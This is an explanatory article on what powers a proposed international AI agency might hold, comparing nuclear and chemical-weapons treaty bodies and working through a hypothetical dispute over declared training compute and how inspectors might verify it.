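# Technical adjudication powers proposed for an international AI agency

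## What would it mean for an international AI agency to rule on something?

An international AI agency is a proposed treaty body through which states would jointly oversee the development of the most powerful AI systems. Most proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A few borrow from CERN, the European physics laboratory. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to rule on AI training. The proposals exist as draft treaties, papers and speeches, and they differ on what the agency could decide. In some it could halt a training run, while in others it would gather figures and pass them on.

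The phrase "IAEA for AI" became common in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among those who looked to the IAEA as a model, and notes that the proposals vary. Most call for an institution that would set and monitor safety standards and spread the benefits of AI. Some would also have it track advanced chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted seven institutional models in the literature, including scientific consensus-building, coordination of policy and regulation, and enforcement of standards or restrictions. The IAEA came up repeatedly under enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-way scheme that treats the IAEA as a precedent both for a standards and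 monitoring body and, through its nuclear fuel bank, for a body that shares access to technology.

### Compute, declarations and audits

Developers train a large AI model by running software that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, using a huge body of data and thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. People write the totals in powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. No training run keeps its chips at full speed, and the share of the peak it achieves is called its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 1e24 FLOP.

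Compute matters to treaty designers mainly because they can measure it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states might ideally restrict dangerous development by requiring international approval of a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe. The science of AI safety is too immature for that, so the paper uses thresholds of pre-training compute (the compute used in the main, first phase of training) as a proxy. Such a threshold measures the size of a training run, not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

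A compute declaration is a statement by a state or developer of how much compute a training run used or will use, and where. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between verifying that declarations are correct and verifying that they are complete. If a developer declares a run of 8e23 FLOP, an agency checks correctness by establishing whether the run really used that much. To check completeness, it has to establish whether there was another run, perhaps in another building, that nobody declared, which it could miss even after confirming every number it received.

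A model audit is an outside examination of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, with access granted for the purpose. The examiner has to exercise a kind of judgement that arms inspectors have often not needed. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) gives the example of sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, so that finding it nearly settles the matter. A cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so an inspector would have to establish whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

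### Four levels of power

A declaration or an audit can lead to very different official acts. The table distinguishes four of them, using the example of a treaty that requires states to declare every run above 1e24 FLOP.

| Level of power | What the agency produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Records, measurements and analysis, which it passes to member states | The declared figure for a run, published next to electricity readings from the data centre |
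| Technical finding | A statement of fact by experts, with no legal effect of its own | "This run used more than 1e24 FLOP" |
| Compliance decision | A decision that a state has or has not kept an obligation, usually by a council of states | "The state broke its duty to declare this run" |
| Binding order | An instruction that a state or developer must obey | "Pause this run" |

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. Suppose experts find that an undeclared run used 1.3e24 FLOP. The state may accept the number and still deny a breach. It might argue that a third of the total was fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and that the treaty does not count fine-tuning, or that the run began before the treaty took effect. Someone then has to interpret the rule, and governments tend to keep that job for themselves. A council can also decide against a state without any technical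 finding, for instance because the state refused to admit inspectors.

An agency can hold different levels of power on different matters. It may have the power to issue orders on one narrow matter and only the power to collect data on everything else. Three existing organisations show how founding texts divide these powers among experts and governments.

### The test-ban organisation: data, with the judgement left to states

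The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions and provides for an organisation with a worldwide network of sensors. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* plans for 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound, and 11 that listen in the oceans. Article IV, paragraph 14 of the treaty (CTBTO, 2023) makes the Technical Secretariat, the organisation's permanent expert staff, responsible for receiving, processing, analysing and reporting on the data. The Secretariat must make all the data, raw and processed, available to every member state.

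The secretariat's International Data Centre locates each event, attaches uncertainties, and applies standard criteria to screen out events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear causes. Its bulletin gives a number for how well each event meets those criteria. But under paragraph 18 of Part I of the Protocol, the bulletins are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements belong to the states. Even when a state asks the Centre's experts to help it identify the source of a particular event, under paragraph 20 the resulting analysis counts as the product of that state, although every other member can see it.

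On paper the same treaty goes much further, allowing any member to request an on-site inspection. A 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide, and approval requires at least 30 votes in favour (Article IV, paragraph 46). The inspectors would look for evidence of a nuclear explosion and report "factual findings", to which individual inspectors may add differing observations. The inspected state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft, and the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, attaches the state's comments to the report. The council would then review the report and address whether any non-compliance had occurred (paragraph 65). Article V lets the full conference of member states suspend a violator's treaty rights, recommend collective measures to the other members, or take the case to the United Nations.

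The treaty also provides for findings and compliance decisions. These provisions have never been used because the treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, has not entered into force (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The sensors are running, but the council and the inspectorate are not yet operating. Anyone who proposes a test-ban organisation for AI would need to specify whether they mean the organisation as it operates now or as the treaty describes it.

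### The chemical weapons organisation: experts find facts, a council acts on them

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the cleanest division between the second and third levels. According to *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the convention clearly sets out what each organ does when a state is suspected of non-compliance. Article VIII of the convention makes the Technical Secretariat responsible for verification. Under paragraph 40, the Secretariat's staff must inform the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, if doubts arise about a state's compliance that they cannot resolve with that state.

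The sharpest instrument is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at the request of another state. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the path:

1. A member state sends its request to the council and to the Director-General at the same time. The inspection proceeds unless the council quickly votes to stop it.
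2. The inspectors go in for the "sole purpose of determining facts" (paragraph 9).
3. Their final report contains factual findings and an assessment of how much access and cooperation the state gave them (paragraph 21). The Director-General sends it promptly to the two states in dispute, the council and all other members.
4. The council reviews the report and addresses whether non-compliance has occurred, whether the request stayed within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right (paragraph 22).
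5. If the council concludes that further action may be necessary, it takes measures or makes recommendations to the conference of all members (paragraph 23).

On this path, an inspector can write that a tank held a certain chemical and that guards kept the team out of the next building, and governments determine what those facts mean in law. Article IX does not require the inspector to write that a state has violated the convention. The assessment of access matters a good deal because it puts obstruction on the record even where the inspectors could establish nothing else. A compute inspector would need the same way to report that a data centre operator had refused to provide logs.

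The OPCW's powers weaken towards the fourth level. The council may "request" that a state put things right within a set time (Article VIII, paragraph 36). If the state does not, the matter goes to the conference under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. According to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by India's national authority for the convention, the conference can restrict the state's rights and privileges, and it refers grave cases to the United Nations. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in this way, but Russia's support for Syria blocked anything stricter in the UN Security Council. Wasil, who recounts the case, incorrectly writes that the OPCW can remove a member. Under Article VIII, paragraph 2, a state party "shall not be deprived of its membership".

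### The IAEA: from inspector to board

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the corresponding process in a few sentences. Inspectors who find a breach must tell the Director General, who then has to pass their report on to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks the article into steps and places the formal finding with the Board.

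Fact and judgement are harder to separate at the IAEA than at the OPCW. Article XII.C makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", so their report is already an opinion on compliance, though it has no formal standing until the Board agrees. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as clear and automatic in theory, but warns of the "treacherous political waters" that the agency's staff must navigate to make an actual report.

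Iran's case shows the two levels separately. In December 2015 the then Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board a "final assessment" of long-standing questions about possible military dimensions of Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). This was a technical finding that an official presented to governments. A compliance decision followed on 9 September 2026, when the 35-country Board adopted a resolution reporting Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to IntelliNews, in *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran rejected the resolution's legal basis. Such decisions are rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

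The IAEA does have something close to a power to issue orders, though only in a narrow field. Article XII.A lets it examine and approve the design of a nuclear facility, require the operator to keep records and observe safety measures, and approve the method for chemically processing spent fuel. If a state fails to correct a breach, the Board can direct the suspension of assistance and call for the return of materials. These powers resemble the licensing authority that some people want for AI, but they apply only to the agency's own projects and to arrangements in which the parties have asked it to apply safeguards, and only "to the extent relevant" to each. The strongest sanction is taking back what the agency or its members supplied. An AI agency could use the same sanction only if it supplied something it could withdraw, such as chips or computing time.

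The IAEA works by the consent of its members and has no enforcement authority of its own, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The UN Charter requires member states to carry out Security Council decisions, so an order that binds an unwilling state would normally come from the Council, which might not issue one.

### Which of the IAEA's tools carry over

Most of the argument over an "IAEA for AI" has concerned the institution as a whole. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme, without taking a side in that argument. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in model development and in compute, and assesses its technical difficulty, whether it would need many states to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start.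 Many of the IAEA tools measure nuclear material and have no obvious counterpart. Several do not depend on such measurements, and Krawec works through three examples in detail.

The highest-rated option is a database of open sources. Twice a day, IAEA software gathers news reports, government publications, journal articles and social media posts, tags them by country and facility, and ranks them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. An AI version could cover model releases, patent filings and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without any state's or developer's consent.

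Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and risks, and they could add compute summaries, incident reports or the results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. This reporting depends on the companies' willingness to provide it.

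Krawec gives the third example, the physical inventory listing, a low rating. A nuclear facility must count and measure all its nuclear material and submit an itemised list, which the IAEA compares with its inspectors' measurements to detect losses. The AI equivalent would be a confidential inventory of a data centre's hardware, including processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling. Krawec considers the idea sound, but it requires a central body with the power to compel such reports, and none exists.

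These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to start, not how much the results would prove. The two easier tools yield fairly weak evidence. For example, a database of press releases could raise suspicion about a training run but could hardly establish that it passed 1e24 FLOP. The inventory is the tool most likely to support a technical finding about compute, but it needs an agency first. Krawec also attributes much of the IAEA's success to cross-checking state reports against inspections and outside information, a benefit that shrinks if the world adopts only the tools that need nobody's permission.

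### Why "IAEA-like" does not settle the matter

The comparison does convey that the inspectors would work for an institution. The parties could instead inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that in bilateral treaties the parties inspect each other 95% of the time. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched the trucks leave, with no international agency involved. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones, though still in slightly under half of cases.

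The label "IAEA for AI" barely specifies what the agency could decide. The IAEA collects data, its staff make findings, its Board decides on compliance, and within its own projects it can attach conditions and withdraw help. A proposal could copy any one of these functions and fairly use the label. It could also copy the IAEA's division of labour with national authorities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the international body as verifying and reporting while each state regulates its own nuclear industry. An AI agency on that model would not license training runs, though many readers will take "IAEA for AI" to mean a body that does.

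The subject of the ruling can change as well, and this is where the analogy with nuclear inspection is weakest. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count, so judging them takes an inspector as capable as the inspected. It adds that a proposal which ignores this copies the institution without the knowledge its authority rests on. The objection is serious for model audits but weaker for compute declarations, because chips, electricity and operations are physical quantities. An agency that confined itself to these would be doing work somewhat like an IAEA inspector's.

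## What would a dispute over declared training compute turn on?

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run above 1e24 FLOP, and a state runs a site with 1,024 H100-equivalents for 30 days. Chips, speed and time together set a ceiling on what the site can have done:

1,024 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6e24 FLOP

The state declares that it trained a single model there, with 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 7.7 trillion tokens (word fragments). Engineers estimate the compute of such a run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four to work out how to change the parameters (the backward pass). For this model, the formula gives 9.2e23 FLOP, which is 35% of the ceiling and 8% below the cap.

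A rival state does not believe the declaration. Its experts say that a competent operator would have reached 40% utilisation, which would put the training compute at 1.05e24 FLOP. That would be a breach, because the site crosses the cap at 38% utilisation.

Neither the state's 35% utilisation figure nor the rival's 40% was measured. To prove 40%, the rival would have to show where the extra 1.3e23 operations went. The model may have been trained on 8.8 trillion tokens instead of 7.7 trillion, or it may have more parameters than declared, nearly 23 billion. The declaration may also be accurate, with the chips having done a second, undeclared job. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, training commonly reaches around 50% utilisation, and utilisation across all kinds of work runs from below 1% to around 90%, so 35% and 40% are both plausible.

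### Which operations count

The two states have to agree on what counts as training compute before anyone measures it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a draft treaty with a cap of 1e24 FLOP and detailed definitions, but even these leave room for argument.

The first issue would be number format. Developers can store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which is less precise but lets an H100 process them about twice as fast. That raises the site's ceiling to 5.3e24 FLOP, so the chips need only 19% utilisation to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a run of 9.2e23 8-bit operations counts in full. If a treaty instead counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, the same run would count as 4.6e23,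 and the state could more than double it without a breach.

Chips also repeat some work, because training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputing them for the backward pass. "Model FLOP" counts each operation once, while "hardware FLOP" includes the repeats. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the multiplier rises from 6 to 8 and the declared run comes to 1.23e24 hardware FLOP. The state could have declared its model, data and chips truthfully and still be over a cap that counts hardware FLOP.

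The parties could also dispute whether an abandoned run counts toward the total. The state's declared total is 7.6e22 FLOP below the cap, about two and a half days of work at the declared speed. If the developers had abandoned an earlier attempt after 8e22 FLOP because the model was learning badly, counting it would put the total just over the cap. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which developers try out many settings, but they leave open whether an abandoned attempt belongs to the run that replaced it.

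Later fine-tuning raises the same question about where a run ends. The draft sets a separate limit of 1e23 for training after a model's main training. Read literally, it would let the state add 9e22 of fine-tuning to its model, for a total of 1.01e24, without either run exceeding its limit. That total would breach a treaty that counted all the compute used to train one model.

Using synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote, moves compute outside the training run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 2 trillion of the 7.7 trillion tokens, writing them took another 2.8e23 FLOP, perhaps at a different site a year earlier. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which seems to exclude this work. The definition does cover reinforcement learning and self-play, in which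 a model generates output and learns from it in one process.

| What the treaty counts | Total FLOP | Against a cap of 1e24 |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run, by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | 9.2e23 | Under |
| The same run in 8-bit arithmetic, each operation counted as half | 4.6e23 | Under |
| The declared run with a fully repeated forward pass | 1.23e24 | Over |
| The declared run and an abandoned attempt of 8e22 | 1.004e24 | Just over |
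| The declared run and 9e22 of later fine-tuning | 1.01e24 | Over |
| The declared run and the writing of 2 trillion synthetic tokens | 1.20e24 | Over |

### What inspectors could measure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) says it helps a verifier to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. A chip register deals with location. Scher and colleagues would have states list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with the type, number, serial numbers and connections of its chips, and update the list every 90 days. Once inspectors have checked the entries, the register sets an upper limit on the compute a site could have used in a given period. At a small enough site that would end the dispute, since 389 H100-equivalents working in 16-bit arithmetic cannot reach 1e24 operations in 30 days even at full speed. With 1,024 chips,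 it rules out only the most extreme accusations. Inspectors would also need to confirm the chips' actual speed, because a manufacturer could collude with its own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing the chips with known ones, or taking some apart to scan their layers.

Electricity meters are good at showing how long the machines ran. That matters here, because at the declared speed the site would pass the cap after 32 and a half days. Turning power into operations is much harder. In principle an inspector adds up, over the whole period,

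operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

where P is the power the chips draw and E is the number of operations they get from each joule of energy. But E depends on the number format, on how much data moves to and from memory, on clock speed and on cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. To separate the declared 9.2e23 from the cap, the total error has to stay below about 8%.

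A power reading may also fit more than one kind of work, which a state could exploit. In a simplified case from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. A state could do 200 operations on each server and claim only 100 on each. The paper proposes rejecting combinations of claims that no efficient operator would choose.

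Network readings show how the chips exchanged data. A device on the cables could record a random sample of the traffic and compare it with what the declared job should produce. It could also reveal whether data was leaving the building to join a larger run elsewhere. The strongest versions, which would capture all traffic between chips, require new hardware next to the chips, and the recordings are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and nobody shares the key. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says more generally that power meters and bandwidth monitors can certify their own measurements but not the computation inside.

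Training logs are the most direct evidence of the token count, because they normally record each step, its time and the amount of data, but the state's own developers keep them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds its proposals around cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from a file that do not reveal its contents. If the state hands over a commitment to its logs every day, it can later prove that they are the ones it had at the time. This stops it from rewriting the logs after the rival complains. Commitments cannot show whether the logs were false from the start, although the engineers who worked on the run might tell an inspector in a private interview if they were.

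Saved checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training, would quickly settle an accusation that the state trained a bigger model than it declared, because anyone with access can count the parameters. This assumes the snapshots are of the model the state actually trained. The number of training tokens can't be counted this way. A model trained on 8.8 trillion tokens should perform slightly better than one trained on 7.7 trillion, but the known trends linking compute to performance are too rough to support a treaty case over a difference of 14%.

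An inspector can put these pieces together through what researchers call compute accounting, which means checking whether the declared work explains all the hours the chips were running. The chips at the site ran for 737,000 chip-hours in total. If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 648,000 of them and leaves 89,000, or 12%, unexplained. At an assumed 50% the unexplained share rises to 30%, and at 35% it disappears. The result therefore depends on the utilisation figure, which is the number in dispute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends assuming a high utilisation, so that a state cannot hide work by being more efficient than expected. It acknowledges that an honest operator that uses its chips inefficiently would then fail the test, and suggests helping such operators to run their chips better.

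### Running part of the work again

A more direct check is re-execution, in which the inspector starts from one saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint on the same data, and compares the result with that next checkpoint. Jia and colleagues described a version of this in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning". In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed using the idea for arms-control-style verification. Chips would occasionally log values from the model during training, and inspectors could test the developer's account against them.

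Re-execution shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but it does not by itself show that the state got the result that way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "training" code that simply overwrites the model with values worked out beforehand and hidden in the data. Re-running such code would reproduce the declared result perfectly. As a defence, the state can be required to start from verifiably random values and take its data in a verifiably random order, which defeats any trick that needs a carefully arranged sequence. Inspectors can also check whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data most recently used to train it, as real checkpoints do. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and no known theory rules out new attacks.

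The most likely way to cheat is to omit part of the training run from the record. If the state used 8.8 trillion tokens, it could cut about a trillion and present the two remaining parts as one continuous run. An inspector who reran the recorded segments could then reproduce every one except the segment containing the join. If the record has 1,000 segments and the inspector picks 20 at random, the chance of finding that segment is 2%. Checking every segment with a test that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights, would work better than rerunning a few.

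An undeclared second job is even harder to detect, because the declared run is real and inspectors can reproduce every part of it. Only an accounting of chip-hours could reveal the second job, by showing hours that the declared run doesn't account for. A dishonest state would try to explain those hours with invented work. It might claim to have answered the same batch of user requests several times, or submit code padded with instructions that the chips never ran. Inspectors can look for duplicates and useless instructions, though the useless instructions appear harder to spot.

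### Refereed delegation

Re-running everything would take a second cluster of similar size. Refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum set out for ordinary computer programs in 2013, lets a referee with little computing power decide between two parties who claim different results from the same program. With a training run of 100,000 steps, each of which adjusts the model once, it works like this:

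1. Both parties start from the same code, data, settings and initial model. Each performs the whole run and keeps a record of the model's state as it goes.
2. Each sends the referee a hash of its final state. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file, however small, gives a different one. If the two hashes match, there is no dispute.
3. If they differ, the referee asks both for the hash at step 50,000. Matching hashes there mean that the parties diverged later, and different hashes mean that they had already diverged.
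4. The referee halves the remaining stretch again and again. After about 17 rounds, one step is left, with a starting state that both parties accept and two different results.
5. The referee recomputes that step alone. A party whose result does not match has given a false account.

The number of rounds grows very slowly. A run of two million steps would need only 21.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to machine learning. A single training step of a large model is a big computation, so the protocol searches within the disputed step for the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, on which the parties disagree. The referee then needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model would take. It need not compute anything if one party has used the wrong operation or fed in data that does not match its earlier hashes.

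They also drop the halving. Because hashes are small, each party sends a whole batch at once, and the referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ. The parties rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, repeating the process until they reach a single step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, this means repeating less than 6% of the training. The alternative with the strongest guarantees, a cryptographic proof that the run took place, takes at least 10,000 times as much compute as the run. For a model with 125 million parameters, 1/160 the size of the one in the example, proving one training step takes about 15 minutes, so proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

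The method works only if two honest parties get identical results, and on ordinary hardware they often do not. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and a single rounding difference changes the hash completely. The referee would then find a disagreement between two honest parties at almost the first step.

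Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add in the same order. It made training a one-billion-parameter model 67% slower on one kind of Nvidia chip and 374% slower on an older, smaller one. So far it works only on a single chip and in 32-bit arithmetic, while the site in the example has 1,024 chips working together in 16 or 8 bits. The state would also have to use such software from the first day, because a referee can't impose an order of addition after a run is over. Reproducible training at scale is possible in principle, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, using its own chips.

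The guarantee also depends on at least one party being honest. If both give false accounts, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. In this dispute, the rival has not trained the model. To become the second party, it or someone acting for it would need the state's code and data and enough chips to repeat all or part of the run. Identical hashes throughout would confirm the declared run but reveal nothing about undeclared ones. *Refereed Learning* (2025) later applies the idea to a different problem, using competing parties to help a referee choose between two models by querying them. This does not show how many operations went into either model.

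### Is it technically possible at all?

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be "technically practically impossible" (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He cited the secrecy around advanced systems, the large number of users, the mix of civilian and military uses, and the speed at which the technology spreads into other products.

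The verification researchers partly agree with him about the present. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They base the second rating on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can spread a large run over many small sites with little loss, and that militaries will insist on secrecy. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that most of the methods it surveys need years of research, and calls the mutually trusted computers that re-execution requires "a tall order".

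Two of Kozyulin's reasons, the number of users and the spread of the technology, are serious obstacles to a ban on all dangerous AI, which would have to cover small computers and finished models. They matter much less for 1,024 chips in a known building. Kozyulin's concern about secrecy still applies, because re-execution requires the code and training data that a state least wants to show. To address this, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Automated tests would run on the state's data there, and only the results would leave. Harack (2026) argues again in *AI Verification* that states and firms would not have to expose their secrets.

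The commitments that tie the neutral centre's tests to the real run could come from security features in existing AI chips or from new devices on the network. Using existing chips would be quicker to start, but security researchers have often broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions. Separate devices can be simpler, and both sides can inspect them. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on verification hardware good enough for use between states. Some estimates were as low as two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others held that it was impossible.

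To hedge against the failure of any one technology, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. States could start the last three with little preparation. The paper predicts that a determined state would get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Even then, it recommends external devices mainly where a fairly small undeclared share of compute would do no great harm.

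This suggests that Kozyulin is too pessimistic about detecting large violations at known sites, and that a treaty drafter would be too optimistic to expect inspectors to reliably distinguish 35% utilisation from 40%. A second run as big as the declared one would raise the site's utilisation to 70%, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. Using 14% more compute than declared would raise it only from 35% to 40%, which would be much harder to detect.

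### What measurement cannot settle

With enough access, inspectors could determine how many chips the site had, how long they ran, which number format they used and how many parameters the model has. If the state had kept reproducible records from the start, inspectors could also determine whether each recorded step follows from the one before. These are questions of fact, so experts from both states should be able to agree on the answers.

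The treaty has to specify in advance whether training compute includes repeated operations, abandoned attempts, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, because measurement cannot settle that question. Otherwise each government will pick the definition that suits its case, and a dispute over wording will look like a technical one.

The treaty also needs a rule for cases where the range of the inspectors' estimate includes the cap. Suppose they report that the site used between 8.8e23 and 1.04e24 FLOP. If a breach requires the whole range to lie above the cap, the state is not found in breach, and other states learn how much excess compute the margin of error can conceal. If the state must prove that the whole range lies below the cap, it fails even if its declaration was exact. Developers could accept that rule if they knew about it beforehand, because they could plan smaller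 runs to leave a margin.

Someone would still have to decide how to respond to the remaining doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses of increasing severity: a request for clarification, a closer investigation of the site, more intrusive inspection, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and a partial penalty. Choosing among them means weighing the harm of stopping an honest state's training run against the danger of letting a dishonest state finish one. The operation count is only one factor in that choice, and a refusal to hand over the training code might reasonably matter more than a difference of two percentage points in utilisation.

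## Which bodies, existing or proposed, would only collect data and advise?

No existing international body could settle the dispute between the two states in the example over 35% or 40% utilisation. Since 2024 governments have created several international bodies for AI, which review research, hold meetings, train officials or test models that others provide. None of them can enter a data centre or rule on what happened in one. Most do not collect data the way the test-ban organisation does, because they have no instruments of their own and states do not have to report figures to them.

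### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Two of these bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, belong to the United Nations. The UN General Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025 in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, states had agreed to create both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy.

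The UN's AI advisory panel has 40 members. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* quotes its central mandate to issue "evidence-based scientific assessments" that synthesise and analyse existing research. Its main product is a yearly summary report that should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The words "existing research" limit the panel more than anything else in the mandate. The panel can use published work to report what utilisation large training runs usually reach, and perhaps how inaccurate outside estimates of training compute tend to be. It has no way to obtain a particular site's meter readings or training logs, and a conclusion about a named state would be new fact-finding, which nobody has asked it to do.

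The Global Dialogue, a meeting where governments and others discuss AI governance, held its first session in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at a UN dialogue on AI that month, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality. Neither argument has much to do with inspection. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, judges that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding law, and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

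Both bodies follow advice commissioned by the UN Secretary-General. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of his High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, along with other measures such as a standards exchange, a global fund and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It did not recommend an agency with inspectors, but said that states might need to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

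The advisory body held back mainly because of timing. Its interim report of December 2023 had already ranked the possible functions of global governance by how strong an institution each would need, with regular scientific assessment near the bottom and enforcement at the top. Its 2024 recommendations are mostly functions near the bottom. This order is reasonable, but it leaves open who would announce that the risks had become serious enough for the next step. The scientific panel is the obvious candidate, but it would have to rely on research that others chose to publish, and the developers with the most advanced systems can withhold their results.

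### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks more like an agency, because it has a founding treaty, a council and a secretariat. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, lists 37 members by August, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States.

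The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

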